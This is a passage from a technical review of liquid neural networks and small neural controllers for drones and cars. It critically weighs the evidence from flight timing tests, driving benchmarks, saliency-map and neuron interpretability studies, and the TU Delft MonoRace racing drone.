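The most substantial test of liquid-style control in flight by a group not involved in the MIT flights also uses a different task. In *LNN-Fly* (2026), Huang, Chen and colleagues at the Shenzhen Institute for Advanced Study built a drone that avoids obstacles using lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Lidar does not record colour or shadow, so moving from a wood to a patio would change its readings much less than it changes a camera image. The study therefore provides little evidence about unfamiliar scenery. It mainly tests how the controller handles irregular timing and the move from a simple simulator to a more detailed one, and then to a real drone.

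Small networks reduce the lidar scan and ten numbers describing the drone's state to 112 features. A recurrent core with 32 units processes these, and the output is a desired acceleration plus a velocity correction. Huang and colleagues describe the core as a CfC, but its equation is closer to the older LTC:

dh/dt = ω·(κ − h) − λ·h

The first term pulls the state *h* towards a target κ at a rate ω, and the second makes it leak away at a rate λ. The LTC has the same two terms, with *f* in place of ω, the constant *A* in place of κ and the constant 1/τ in place of λ. Here the network computes all three from its input. If they stay fixed between two frames, the equation has an exact solution:

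h_new = k·h + (1 − k)·κ·ω/(ω + λ), where k = e^(−(ω + λ)·Δt)

With ω = 4, λ = 1 and κ = 1 (rates per second), this unit settles at 0.8 with a time constant of 0.2 seconds, like the example neuron from earlier. If the network raises λ to 16, the time constant drops to 0.05 seconds and the settling point to 0.2, so the unit quickly loses most of what it held. In a flight that Huang and colleagues illustrate, λ stayed low while the drone rounded a large obstacle and rose sharply after the drone had passed it.

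The team trained the network in a differentiable simulator, which let them calculate how each command affected the penalties for collisions, poor tracking and jerky flight many steps later. This simulator treated the drone as a point with mass. The team then tested the network in a more realistic simulator that ran standard autopilot software, in a space 35 m long with 100 to 130 obstacles. They compared it with a standard CfC of similar size, an earlier learned controller called Diff-Fly, and EGO-Planner V2, which plans a path by optimisation instead of learning.

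Each controller made 50 flights at each speed in each of three obstacle fields. Huang and colleagues report that theirs had the best overall combination of success and short paths as speed and clutter increased. They plot the success rates as curves and state only one in the text, EGO-Planner's 18% in the third field at 5 m/s. All the controllers ran at the same update rate, but the planner used the full sensor data its designers intended, so the comparison is between two complete systems, not just two ways of computing a command.

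### Late frames and stale scans

The timing tests are more informative because they compare several networks on the same course. The drone flew at 4 m/s through the second field, where obstacles were on average 98 cm apart. The team slowed the controller, refreshed the lidar only at every third or fifth step, or switched between two control rates every two seconds. One version of LNN-Fly used a fixed time step of 33 milliseconds instead of the true elapsed time. The table gives the number of successful flights out of 20 for some conditions.

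| Control rate and lidar refresh | LNN-Fly | LNN-Fly, assumed time | Standard CfC | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Hz, every step | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 Hz, every 5th step | 18 | 19 | 17 | 11 |
| 10 Hz, every step | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 Hz, every 3rd step | 20 | 17 | 17 | 11 |
| 8 Hz, every step | 18 | 15 | 18 | 15 |
| 8 Hz, every 5th step | 13 | 9 | 13 | 5 |
| 5 Hz, every step | 12 | 5 | 10 | failed |
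| 30 and 5 Hz in turn, every 3rd step | 14 | 7 | 14 | failed |

At 5 Hz, the drone covers 80 cm between commands, almost the distance from one obstacle to the next, so 12 successes in 20 is a respectable result. Giving the network the correct elapsed time clearly helped. In the worked example, the unit should keep 37% of its old state over a step of 0.2 seconds, but if the step is set to 33 milliseconds, it keeps 85%, and its memory lags far behind the drone. This comparison may overstate the benefit, since giving a network the wrong time could do more harm than never giving it the time.

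At a control rate of 30 Hz, the assumed time is correct, so the first two columns should differ only by chance if both versions use the same weights. They differ by one flight in the second row and by two in a condition not in the table, so gaps of that size between LNN-Fly and the standard CfC are weak evidence of a real difference. Over all 12 combinations of control rate and lidar refresh, with failures counted as zero, LNN-Fly succeeded in 181 of 240 flights and the standard CfC in 171, a gap of about one standard error. The new equation may be slightly better than the standard CfC, but these flights do not establish that.

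Both did far better than the LSTM, which succeeded in 113. This is independent evidence that a liquid network can tolerate bad timing better than a gated network that treats every time step alike. It is weaker evidence about the neurons themselves, because Huang and colleagues say that the standard CfC and Diff-Fly had the same training as LNN-Fly but don't describe how they trained the LSTM. They also did not test an LSTM with elapsed time as an input, a control that Quach's team had included in its simulator.

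It is unclear how far these conditions lay outside the training data, and Huang and colleagues give two different accounts of the training. When describing the set-up, they say that training included control intervals that varied around 30 Hz, lidar scans that arrived out of step, and a two-step delay before each command took effect. When describing the timing tests, they say that the networks had trained at a fixed 30 Hz. If the first account is correct, the networks had already trained with irregular timing, and the tests measured how well they coped with larger irregularities of a familiar kind. Huang and colleagues do not state how widely the intervals varied in training.

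In a separate comparison at the end of training, the network without the forgetting term λ was about as safe but flew much more slowly. Diff-Fly also did well in the training simulator, but lost more of its performance in the realistic one.

### Twenty flights down a corridor

Huang and colleagues then put the network on a real quadcopter without further training. It flew through an outdoor forest at up to 4 m/s and along a narrow indoor corridor at 2 m/s. It completed 20 corridor flights without a collision, some with the controller running at 10 Hz and some at 30 Hz.

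This is a good demonstration of zero-shot transfer, although 20 flights without a collision are compatible with a failure rate above 10%. No other network flew the corridor, so the test does not compare networks. The control rates also made the test mild. In the simulated timing tests, all four networks had succeeded in every flight with fresh lidar data at 10 and 30 Hz, at twice the speed of the real flights. The real flights did not include the 5 Hz and stale-scan conditions in which the LSTM had broken down.

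The network usually needed about 2.5 milliseconds per step on the drone's ordinary processor. In the slowest 5% of steps, it took more than 27 milliseconds, and preparing the lidar data took another 4 to 9. At 30 Hz, a step lasts 33 milliseconds, so a few commands may have come late even in normal flight. Such a drone can therefore have irregular timing even when its neural network is small. The success rate drops substantially when obstacles move fast, because the system does not predict their motion.

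### Driving scores that barely differ

Driving tests by other researchers have found much smaller differences. *Neuronal Attention Circuit (NAC) for Representation Learning* (Razzaq and Zhao, 2026) proposes a rival design that applies the NCP's wiring to attention, a method by which a network weighs parts of its input against one another. The paper compares this design with 19 other networks. Four of these are liquid networks, namely LTCs and CfCs, each with full connections and with NCP wiring.

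For the CarRacing simulator, they recorded about 48,000 images while a trained agent drove, and scored each network on how often it chose the same action as the agent, out of five options. For the Udacity driving simulator, a person drove for 50 minutes and the networks predicted the steering value. The table gives results for the liquid networks and some of the others, with the standard deviation over five rounds of training and testing.

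| Network | CarRacing: accuracy | Udacity: squared error |
|---|---|---|
| CfC, NCP wiring | 80.73% ± 0.22 | 0.0212 ± 0.0014 |
| CfC, fully connected | 80.59% ± 0.33 | 0.0198 ± 0.0022 |
| LTC, NCP wiring | 79.19% ± 1.55 | 0.0228 ± 0.0022 |
| LTC, fully connected | 76.37% ± 3.01 | 0.0245 ± 0.0024 |
| CT-RNN | 80.21% ± 0.27 | 0.0206 ± 0.0013 |
| Phased LSTM | 80.35% ± 0.38 | 0.0186 ± 0.0015 |
| Standard attention | 79.99% ± 0.49 | 0.0185 ± 0.0017 |
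| NAC, main version | 80.59% ± 1.82 | 0.0173 ± 0.0006 |

On CarRacing, almost every network scored close to 80%. The wired CfC had the highest average, 0.01 percentage points above the best version of NAC, which Razzaq and Zhao name as the winner. That difference is too small to show that either network is better. On the Udacity recordings, the two LTCs and the wired CfC had the three largest errors of the 19 comparison networks.

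These scores are weak evidence for or against the advantages that the MIT group claims. Both tests used recorded images, so steering errors could not build up. The networks also processed each frame separately, so a recurrent network had no earlier frames to remember. Liquid and ordinary neurons would have little chance to perform differently in such a test, because the front end does most of the processing.

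Razzaq and Zhao also ran a closed-loop test on CarRacing in which the background colours and textures changed but the track layout stayed the same. NAC succeeded in 70% of episodes and an attention network called ContiFormer in 55%, while three others stayed below 50%. The accuracy of these five networks on recorded frames had differed by only 0.6 percentage points, so it was again a poor predictor of driving performance. The closed-loop test did not include any liquid networks, although it was the test most relevant to them.

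The study does contain a negative result on out-of-distribution data, from a task unrelated to vehicles. The networks learned to predict when a machine bearing would wear out, then made predictions for two other collections of bearings without further training. On one, all four liquid networks were among the six worst of the 19, and the wired CfC scored 94 while a CT-RNN scored 40 (lower is better). On the other, the same CfC scored 27 and was among the best. The results varied widely between rounds, and Razzaq and Zhao describe an extensive search for good settings for their own design but not for its rivals. Even so, the results don't support the idea that liquid networks generalise better whatever the task.

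### Simulated control with noise and delays

Stănușoiu's diploma thesis at TU Wien, *Modeling system dynamics In partially-observable environments using biologically-inspired recurrent neural networks* (2025), used liquid networks (LTCs and CfCs) to summarise past observations and actions for TD-MPC2, a reinforcement learning method that plans ahead with a learned model. The thesis tested them on standard simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart and making a figure walk, with some measurements hidden and sensor noise and delays added.

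The additions made the controller considerably more robust to noise and let it perform optimally without measuring velocity. One version also learned to swing up a two-jointed pendulum driven at only one joint, which the original method failed to do. A single observation does not contain velocity, but any network that remembers earlier positions can estimate it. The improvement over a method without memory therefore supports adding memory, but showing whether that memory should be liquid requires a comparison with an LSTM in the same role. TU Wien also helped develop the 19-neuron car network, so the thesis is less independent than the work from Shenzhen.

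### Surveys that pass the claim on

Some papers also repeat the 2023 result without testing it. *Accuracy, Memory Efficiency and Generalization* (Zong, Bierly and colleagues, 2025), a review of liquid and ordinary recurrent networks, describes robust decisions in drastically changed flight scenes as unique to liquid networks. It cites the article on the chair flights, in which the LSTM reached the chair on the lawn slightly more often than the liquid NCP did.

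Like MIT's announcement, the review by Zong and colleagues contrasts liquid networks with ordinary ones whose parameters are fixed after training. But an LTC's parameters are fixed after training too, as Zong and colleagues correctly explain earlier in the review.

Their own experiments involve prediction, not control. When an LTC and an LSTM learned to predict the movements of a simulated walking figure, the LSTM had a slightly lower training loss throughout and the LTC took longer to train. On records from intensive-care patients, a CfC and a gated recurrent unit were equally accurate when predicting one step ahead. When each network built on its own predictions for five steps, the CfC's error was 10–11% lower. This result is relevant to vehicles because a controller's errors also affect its later inputs, but the advantage is modest and comes from one data set.

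Thu, Oo and Supnithi (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Liquid Neural Networks and LSTM for Sequential Pattern Recognition*, also cite the drone flights as evidence that liquid networks generalise better. They compared CfCs with LSTMs on handwritten digits recorded by a motion-sensitive camera, sketches, lines of handwriting and hospital records used to predict sepsis, and removed some time steps to imitate sensor failures. They report that the CfCs were more robust where the data were naturally spread over time or had many gaps. They also suggest that liquid networks are better suited to autonomous navigation, although none of their four tests involved navigation.

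## What a person can read from a small network

The team that built the 19-neuron driving network also claims that people can understand how it drives. In MIT CSAIL's release, Hasani says that "the role of every single cell at any driving decision can be identified", and that this is not possible with larger networks.

Whether the claim is true depends on what it means to understand a network. In his thesis, Hasani notes that interpretability has no formal definition, and uses the word to cover causality, fairness, robustness, reliability, usability and trust. Three narrower abilities are easier to test: seeing which parts of the camera image influence the network, naming what a single neuron responds to, and predicting the network's command in a new situation. Having one of these abilities does not guarantee the others. Someone who knows that a network responds to the road edge may still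 not know whether it will turn in time on a tight bend, which is mostly what an engineer who has to approve a vehicle needs to know.

### Maps of the image

The car and drone teams both made their saliency maps with an algorithm called VisualBackProp, which Bojarski and others developed for steering networks and described in *VisualBackProp* (2016). It takes less computation than the network itself, so it can run while the vehicle moves.

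Each convolutional layer produces several maps, called channels, which record how strongly one filter responds at each place in the image. *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) sets out the steps:

1. Average the channels of the last convolutional layer into one small map.
2. Enlarge that map to the size of the layer before it.
3. Average the channels of that earlier layer, and multiply the two maps point by point.
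4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 back to the first layer.

In an example with a single row of pixels, the last layer's map is (0, 2), which enlarges to (0, 0, 2, 2). Multiplying this by the earlier layer's average, (3, 1, 0, 4), gives (0, 0, 0, 8). The early response of 3 disappears because the later layer did not respond there, and the last pixel stands out because both layers did. The later layer therefore determines the region and the earlier one supplies the fine detail. The method relies on layers that set negative values to zero, since two negative responses would otherwise multiply into a bright spot.

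For the car, the NCP's maps were brightest at the road edge and the horizon, a pattern Hasani calls unique among AI systems. *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models* (2026), a lane-keeping study, gives some reason to doubt that. It put different recurrent networks, including LSTMs and LTCs, behind front ends with the same structure. In its summer images, the maps for several designs concentrated on the road, and some of these emphasised the horizon.

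Hasani found that noise changed the NCP's maps least. He compared each noisy map with its clean version over 200 frames using the structural similarity index, which multiplies scores for how closely two images match in brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 for identical images. Like the stress tests on recorded drone flights, the index measures only consistency, not whether the maps mark the right things.

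In the drone study, Chahine and colleagues found that the liquid networks' maps highlighted the chair from the start of the flight, more clearly than the other networks' maps did. Varying the brightness, contrast and colour of the training images greatly improved all the networks' maps. But in two flights that they illustrate, the drone lost the chair even though the LSTM's map had highlighted it. They suggest that the network responded to something else in the scene, or that its recurrent part did not use the image features properly.

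### What the maps leave out

VisualBackProp could not have shown which of these explanations was right, because it covers only the convolutional layers. In the car's network, that leaves out the 32 features and all 19 control neurons. Hasani limited the maps to the convolutional layers to compare the part that all the networks shared. *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility* warns that VisualBackProp's maps may not show what contributes to the output, because the algorithm ignores the layers after the convolutions.

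If one channel responds to the kerb and another responds equally strongly to a shadow, the kerb and the shadow appear equally bright on the map, regardless of which one the control neurons use to steer. The map also cannot show whether the kerb makes the car turn left or right.

Researchers have tested other saliency methods for this kind of fault. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards. Some methods, including guided backpropagation, still produced nearly the same maps, so those maps revealed little about what the network had learned. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that many methods barely depend on a network's later layers. One was a common form of layer-wise relevance propagation, and *VisualBackProp* reports that its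 own maps closely resemble that method's.

Neither study tested VisualBackProp, but the algorithm never uses the control neurons' weights. Giving all 253 synapses random values would therefore leave the map of a given frame unchanged, even if the car then drove off the road. The maps do depend on the front end's weights, so they can show that two trained front ends differ, as they did in the car and drone comparisons.

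A more direct check, as with the cube in the simulated flights, is to change the image and see whether the command changes. *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (2017) treats bright regions of the attention map only as candidate causes, tests whether each cluster affects the network's output, and uses the results to refine the map. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) removes parts of a driving model's input scene, and in its examples the map shifts to other plausible cues. It also shows cases where the map missed the correct cause, which may include the need to look both ways before a right turn.

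Both studies used attention networks, so the failures they found do not apply directly to VisualBackProp, but the same procedure would work. Painting the chair out of the frames where the LSTM's map highlighted it would show whether the chair affected the drone's commands.

### Naming what a neuron does

*Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* plots the output and time constant of each NCP neuron during a drive. It also plots 13 NCP cells and 64 LSTM cells against the steering output, coloured by steering angle. A reader might find a neuron active on left-hand bends and call it the left-bend neuron.

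Such a plot shows only that the neuron's activity correlates with the turn, not that it causes the turn. *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics* adds a control by plotting two cells of each network along the same kilometre of road in summer and in winter. A cell whose activity is the same in both seasons probably responds to the shape of the road rather than the colour of the verge.

Hasani and Rus co-wrote both the car study and, three years later, a paper that is more cautious about reading neurons by eye. That paper, *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023), calls direct observation of neurons inefficient and tedious. It adds that even a small network can be hard to interpret if several neurons share one behaviour.

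They used decision trees instead of visual inspection to interpret the neurons. While a trained network drove in a simulator, they recorded each neuron's activity together with the car's true state, such as its speed, its distance from the lane centre and its heading error. For each neuron, they fitted a tree that uses up to three yes-or-no tests of the state to predict the activity. Each route through the tree is a rule, such as "less than 0.2 m to the right of the centre, and pointing no more than 5.7° off the lane's direction". A second tree predicts the rule from the activity, so that a person can interpret the neuron when the true state is unknown.

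Their most useful score is the mutual information gap, which is high when each rule is clearly linked to one neuron. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much a neuron's activity reveals about whether a rule applies. For each rule, the score subtracts the second-highest neuron's mutual information from the highest, then divides by the total uncertainty about the rule. If a rule applies half the time, that uncertainty is 1 bit, so neurons with 0.9 and 0.2 bits give a gap of 0.7. If the second neuron has 0.85 bits instead, the gap is only 0.05, because the two neurons are almost equally informative. The full formula also corrects for overlap between rules, such as "moving fast" and "moving very fast".

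Wang and colleagues compared six designs on balancing a pendulum, making a simulated two-legged figure run, and keeping a simulated car in its lane from camera images. The layers they interpreted had 4, 10 and 8 units, respectively. The last three columns of the table cover only the driving task. Rule accuracy is the share of conditions inferred from a neuron's activity that were true of the car at that moment.

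| Network | Gap: pendulum | Gap: running | Gap: driving | Rules per neuron | Rule accuracy | Route driven without a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCP | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 4.1 | 60% | 100% |
| CfC | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 5.5 | 55% | 99% |
| LSTM | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 4.3 | 52% | 100% |
| Gated recurrent unit | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 3.9 | 62% | 92% |
| ODE-RNN | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 5.3 | 55% | 42% |
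| Fully connected | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 4.9 | 54% | 100% |

The NCP had the largest gap on all three tasks, and in driving its gap was twice that of the next network. On the pendulum, however, the fully connected network had the larger gap, 0.38 to 0.34, when Wang and colleagues required each end point of a tree to cover at least a fifth of the data instead of a tenth. They averaged the pendulum and running scores over five training runs but give no spread for the driving scores, which apparently come from one network per design. In driving, the gated recurrent unit had slightly fewer and more accurate rules than the NCP.

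These results do not favour liquid neurons in general. The CfC, the design that flew best to the red chair, had the second-smallest gap in both running and driving. The CfC tested here lacked the NCP's sparse wiring, which the drone's CfC had, so the NCP's score may be due more to its wiring than to its neurons.

Small size is not a full explanation either. Wang and colleagues also applied their method to 128 features from a Decision Transformer, a much larger model trained on the running task. Its gap was 0.17, between the LSTM's 0.15 and the NCP's 0.22. It scored slightly better than the NCP on their two other measures, which were how steady a neuron's activity is while one rule applies and how closely each neuron keeps to a single rule. However, the larger model left a person with far more rules to read.

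### Taking neurons away

Wang and colleagues then tested some of the readings by removing neurons from the driving NCP, one at a time. Judging by the rules, three of the eight command neurons seemed to matter little. Two mainly followed the car's speed, and the tree for the third contained no rule.

| Command neuron removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route driven without a crash | 24% | 7% | 9% | 100% | 97% | 29% | 3% | 100% |

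The rules had suggested that the car did not need neurons 3, 4 and 7. Someone choosing three of the eight neurons at random would have a 1 in 56 chance of picking these. This result is much better evidence than a plot, because it comes from intervening in the network. It shows that the rules can identify neurons the car does not need. To confirm a more specific description, such as a neuron that corrects the car when it is right of the centre, the researchers would have to show that removing it causes failures mainly on that side.

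The same table shows a drawback of giving each neuron a separate job. Losing any one of the other five neurons left the car able to drive less than a third of the route.

A neuron's activity can also warn of a failure. In the running task, one command neuron peaked when a foot touched down too early or the figure began to flip forwards. The reward for distance covered in the next step averaged 5.4 after an early touchdown, compared with 6.2 otherwise. A flip raised the reward at first by throwing the body forwards, but four steps later the reward was down to 5.0, compared with 6.7 when no flip had begun. An engineer could monitor this neuron while the robot runs, though Wang and colleagues did not test how many falls this would catch or how many false alarms it would raise.

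### Guessing the next command

The driving rules are a weak basis for prediction. Even for the NCP, about 40% of the conditions inferred from a neuron's activity were false at the time. Each rule also describes a single moment, so it leaves out the network's memory. The rules can only include quantities that the researchers chose in advance, so a tree built from speed, position and heading could not show that a neuron responded to shadows.

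Wang and colleagues asked ten people to predict what the car would do. Each question showed the camera image and the rules read from the network's neurons, then offered two steering angles. One was the network's actual command, and the other was a random angle in the opposite direction. They could also answer that they did not know.

They answered 64.8% of the questions about the NCP correctly and 60.3% of those about other networks. This difference could be due to chance, since there were only ten participants and their scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 7 percentage points. Wang and colleagues take scores above 50% as a sign that the rules helped, but the participants also saw the road and could have guessed from a left-hand bend that the car would steer left. A group that saw only the images would have shown how much the rules added.

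The participants also accepted the NCP's rules as helpful in 97% of questions, although they failed to choose the correct steering direction in about 35%. People can therefore find an explanation clear and still be unable to predict whether the car will steer left or right.

Researchers have described some neurons in simulated tasks and correctly picked out three that a driving network did not need. That is well short of identifying the role of every cell in any driving decision. The ten participants had an easier task than an engineer would, because they only had to choose between two directions, not judge whether the angle was safe.

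### Controllers that are readable from the start

A decision tree can also be the controller itself instead of an approximate description of one. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, Paleja and colleagues (2023) trained controllers of this kind, called interpretable continuous control trees. Each branch compares a measurement with a threshold, and each end point holds a short formula for the command. In an invented example, if the gap to the car ahead is under 20 m, the tree sets the acceleration to 0.1 × gap − 2. Anyone can then work out that at a gap of 15 m the car will brake at 0.5 m/s². This calculation gives the actual command, whereas a rule fitted to a neuron may be wrong.

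Paleja and colleagues report that their trees matched or outperformed the rival controllers, by up to 33% in driving scenarios, with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters than deep networks. In their user study, people rated the trees easier to work through by hand, quicker to validate and more interpretable than neural networks. These ratings show how readable people find the trees, but the results from Wang's participants show why ratings alone are not enough. The stronger argument for trees is that a person can check any single decision with arithmetic.

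However, a tree of this kind needs named quantities, such as speed or distance, as its input. A car that steers by camera would still need a convolutional network to estimate them, and a person could follow every branch of the tree correctly even if the distance estimate was wrong. Trees are therefore best suited to controllers that already receive state estimates. In the 19-neuron car controller, replacing the control neurons with a tree would leave almost 99% of the parameters unchanged, and the tree would branch on 32 unnamed image features.

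### A pilot's gaze and a network's map

*Towards Cooperative Flight Control Using Visual-Attention* (Yin, Chahine and colleagues, 2023) describes Air-Guardian, a system that uses a saliency map to decide when a neural network should intervene in flying an aircraft. It compares where the pilot is looking with the VisualBackProp map of a liquid network that can also fly the aircraft. The pilot keeps control if the two agree, and the network intervenes if they differ, for example because too much information has distracted the pilot. To represent the pilot's attention, the system uses either an eye tracker or the saliency map of another network trained to imitate a human pilot.

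The fixed-wing flights were simulated, and the real aircraft was a quadrotor. The experiments therefore show that the handover works, but not how it would perform with a pilot on board a real aeroplane.

The limits of VisualBackProp also matter more when its map helps decide who controls the aircraft than when researchers study the map after a flight. A pilot who checks an instrument for good reason may look away from everything the map marks as important. The map may also mark something that doesn't affect the network's control neurons. In either case, the mismatch between the pilot's gaze and the map could take control away from a pilot who was flying correctly.

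## The three-layer network that won a drone race, and its conventional rivals

A team at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) built a drone controller from a small neural network with three layers of 64 ordinary neurons and no memory. It sends commands straight to the four motors, whereas the liquid networks that flew to a red chair sent desired velocities to a manufacturer's flight controller, which drove the rotors. In April 2025, the TU Delft drone won a competition in Abu Dhabi, then beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. There were 13 rival AI teams, according to *AI Drone from TU Delft outpaces human pilots at World Championship*, a report by the university's news site, Delta.

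*MonoRace*, a preprint from January 2026, describes the system. *Science Robotics* published the study that October, according to Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*. The race also raises the question of whether a small network flies better than a well-tuned conventional controller. The liquid-network flights left this open because they compared networks only with one another.

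### From a camera frame to four motors

The drone weighs 966 g and carries one camera, an inertial sensor and two computers. The larger computer receives 90 images a second and crops each one to an area around the next gates, shrinking it to 384 by 384 pixels if necessary. A convolutional network called GateNet marks the pixels that belong to a gate. A conventional program then fits straight lines to the edges of the marked area and takes the points where they cross as the gate's corners. This works even when GateNet has rounded off a corner.

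The gates have a known size and stand at known coordinates, so the corners reveal where the camera is. A gate that looks half as wide is twice as far away, and its slant in the image gives the viewing angle. A Kalman filter, which weighs measurements by their expected error, combines these positions with the inertial readings. The team made the expected error grow with distance *d* and shrink with the number of corners N_c and gates N_g in view:

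variance = 0.02 · d² / (N_c² · N_g)

The filter's expected error rises from about 5 cm with eight corners of one gate 3 m away to 32 cm with four corners at 9 m, so the filter relies more on the inertial sensor.

The control network then computes new motor commands 500 times a second. It runs on the flight controller, the small processor that would normally run the inner loop. The team left out the inner loop because such loops become unpredictable when the motors are close to their limits. Without one, the network can take a motor from zero to full power in 2 milliseconds. The idea of using a single network for guidance and control came from spacecraft landing. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) traces the drone's AI to its own Advanced Concepts Team.

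The network's 24 inputs describe the drone's position, velocity and orientation relative to the gate, its rate of rotation, its rotor speeds and the location of the gate after that. The number of weights is therefore

24 × 64 + 64 × 64 + 64 × 64 + 64 × 4 = 9,984

Adding one offset for each of the 196 neurons gives 10,180 parameters. (The inputs that *MonoRace* lists come to only 20 numbers, which would make the total slightly smaller.) At 500 updates a second, the network needs about five million multiplications a second, a light load for a 480 MHz processor. These figures leave out GateNet, as the liquid networks' neuron counts left out their front ends.

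### What the reward pays for

The team trained the network by reinforcement learning in a simulator that contained physics but no images. Most of the reward is for progress towards the next gate. In each step of 10 milliseconds, the network earns

min(d_before − d_now, v_max · Δt)

where *d* is the distance to the centre of the gate. A drone that flies straight at the gate at 20 m/s earns 0.2 per step. For the slower, safer networks, the team set v_max to 10 m/s, which caps the reward at 0.1 per step, so flying faster earns nothing extra. A crash costs 10, as much as ten metres of progress. Hitting a gate also ends the attempt, so the network loses everything it could have earned afterwards.

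Smaller penalties discourage fast rotation, crossing a gate off-centre and letting the next gate drift more than 60° from the camera's axis. Without the camera penalty, the network could learn to point the camera away from the gates, because in simulation it always receives its exact position. The drone could then lose track of its position in a real flight. The team added a penalty for abrupt motor commands after an early network overheated the motors by switching them almost entirely between minimum and maximum power.

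The simulated gates were also much narrower than the real ones, with openings of 40 cm for the safest network instead of the competition's 1.5 m. Because the simulator treated the drone as a point, this network learned to keep the drone's centre within 20 cm of the gate's centre, although the real edge was 75 cm away. The extra 55 cm left room for the drone's width and for errors in the position estimate. Engineers build in similar margins when they tune conventional controllers.

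### One network for many possible drones

The team relied heavily on domain randomization. They estimated the drone's thrust, drag, turning behaviour and motor response from fast real flights, then randomly varied each value within a set percentage at the start of each simulated flight. They trained several networks with different ranges of variation and named each after its best time on the real track, so M16 took about 16 seconds and M23 about 23.

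| Setting in training | M16 | M17 | M23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrust coefficient | ±15% | ±40% | ±50% |
| Simple drag | ±20% | ±40% | ±50% |
| Top rotor speed | ±15% | ±33% | ±40% |
| Motor response time | ±30% | ±50% | ±55% |
| Gate opening | 55 cm (45 cm at two gates) | 45 cm | 40 cm |

With a range of ±50%, the strongest simulated drone produces three times the thrust of the weakest at the same rotor speed, compared with 1.35 times for a range of ±15%. A network without memory cannot measure its drone's thrust over the first few seconds and adjust. It has to fly in a way that suits every drone in the range, so it must turn early enough for the weakest one. This is one reason M23 was slower than M16, along with the cap on its reward for speed.

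The lack of memory also makes M16 and M23 less sensitive to changes in timing. The simulator advanced in steps of 10 milliseconds, while the real network computed a command every 2 milliseconds. That could be a serious shift for a recurrent network with a fixed time step. M16 and M23 use only the present state, so their calculations don't depend on the time since the last command.

### Two laps in 16.56 seconds

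The track filled a hall of 100 by 30 m and had 11 square gates. At one point, the drones had to fly through an upper gate and dive straight back through a gate below it. Teams flew the same model of drone, which the organisers supplied, and could not use any outside positioning system. M17 won the main event, in which each AI team had 15 minutes to record its fastest two laps.

In the semi-final against a human pilot, M16 later completed two laps in 16.59 seconds by the organisers' clock, or 16.56 seconds by the drone's own timing. It reached 28.2 m/s (102 km/h) on the track. M17 had taken 17.18 seconds in the quarter-final.

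The published results give no time for the human pilot in any of the three heats against the Delft drone, and none for either side in the final, so they show who won but not by how much. In heats without the Delft drone, human pilots recorded times such as 19.14, 19.71 and 20.74 seconds, so M16 was probably more than two seconds faster than they could reliably fly.

### How often the drone finished

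A time trial that counts only the fastest run rewards speed much more than reliability. M17 won the main event although it completed five of its seven flights. The most reliable network, M23, completed 38 of its 43 flights (88.4%). *MonoRace* attributes most of M23's mishaps to development work or hardware.

Both of M17's crashes began with accelerometer errors. Hard turns and vibration pushed the sensor past its limit of 16 g (16 times the acceleration of gravity), after which its readings were badly wrong and the position estimate drifted. The team then programmed the filter to compare each reading with the acceleration predicted by a physical model of the drone, and to use the prediction when the two differ too much. M17 completed two of four flights without this correction and all three flights with it. Three successes in a row would happen one time in eight even if the chance of success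 were still 50%, so the recording of a crash is better evidence. On that recording, the corrected estimate followed the drone's real path into the gate, while the uncorrected one departed from it.

The camera's long cable sometimes touched other electronics, which corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images in ten recorded flights. The drone completed one full run with half of its images corrupted. In another, with 75% corrupted, it flew more than 25 m without a usable image and passed one gate before hitting the next. These results are impressive for the perception software, which discards corners that do not fit the expected gate, but they are little evidence of how well the control network works, because it never received the images.

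The team also flew each network 100 times in simulation, varying every parameter by up to 30%. The average simulated times closely matched the real ones, but the simulated crash rates were less reliable predictors. All the networks completed roughly 90% of their simulated flights, close to M23's 88.4% in reality, but this agreement means little because the crashes had different causes. Some of the real crashes were caused by errors in the camera-based position estimate, which the simulator did not model properly.

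On M16's fastest lap, the forces, turning moments and rotor speeds differed widely from the model's predictions. They mostly stayed within a band of ±30% but sometimes left it, and the drone kept flying. This is evidence that M16 is robust to unfamiliar dynamics, but it comes from a single successful lap. Values outside the band were also not always outside the training data, because the team had varied most of M16's parameters by 40% or more.

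### A known track and square gates

The drone had a map of the gates, although Live Science writes that it flew without "a preloaded map of the course". The perception software used the gates' coordinates to work out the drone's position, and the control network's inputs included the location of the next gate, so the drone did not have to discover the route. The rules prevented teams from measuring the track precisely, so the map may have contained small errors.

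The team trained the network on the layout of this same track, so the flights did not test it on a new one. A different course would require at least new tests and probably new training. The corner detector depends on rectangular gates, so the system would need a new way of finding its position if the gates were round, whereas a human pilot could fly through them without practice.

The drone could not detect other aircraft either. In a race with four AI drones flying at once, it took off first and flew much faster than the slowest, but it hit another team's drone while lapping it and finished third. The win in Abu Dhabi is therefore strong evidence only about fast flight on a known, otherwise empty course. The only conditions that went beyond the training data were the real drone's dynamics and its sensor faults.

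### Swift and the contest with human pilots

An earlier drone, Swift, beat champion pilots in 2022. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues at the University of Zurich published the work in *Nature* in 2023. According to *MonoRace*, Swift won several heats on an indoor track and recorded the fastest time, with a top speed of about 22 m/s. It used a stereo camera as well as a forward-facing one, and the team used a motion-capture system to train a correction for its sensing errors. Popular Science's *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* stresses that Swift's races took place in a controlled laboratory.

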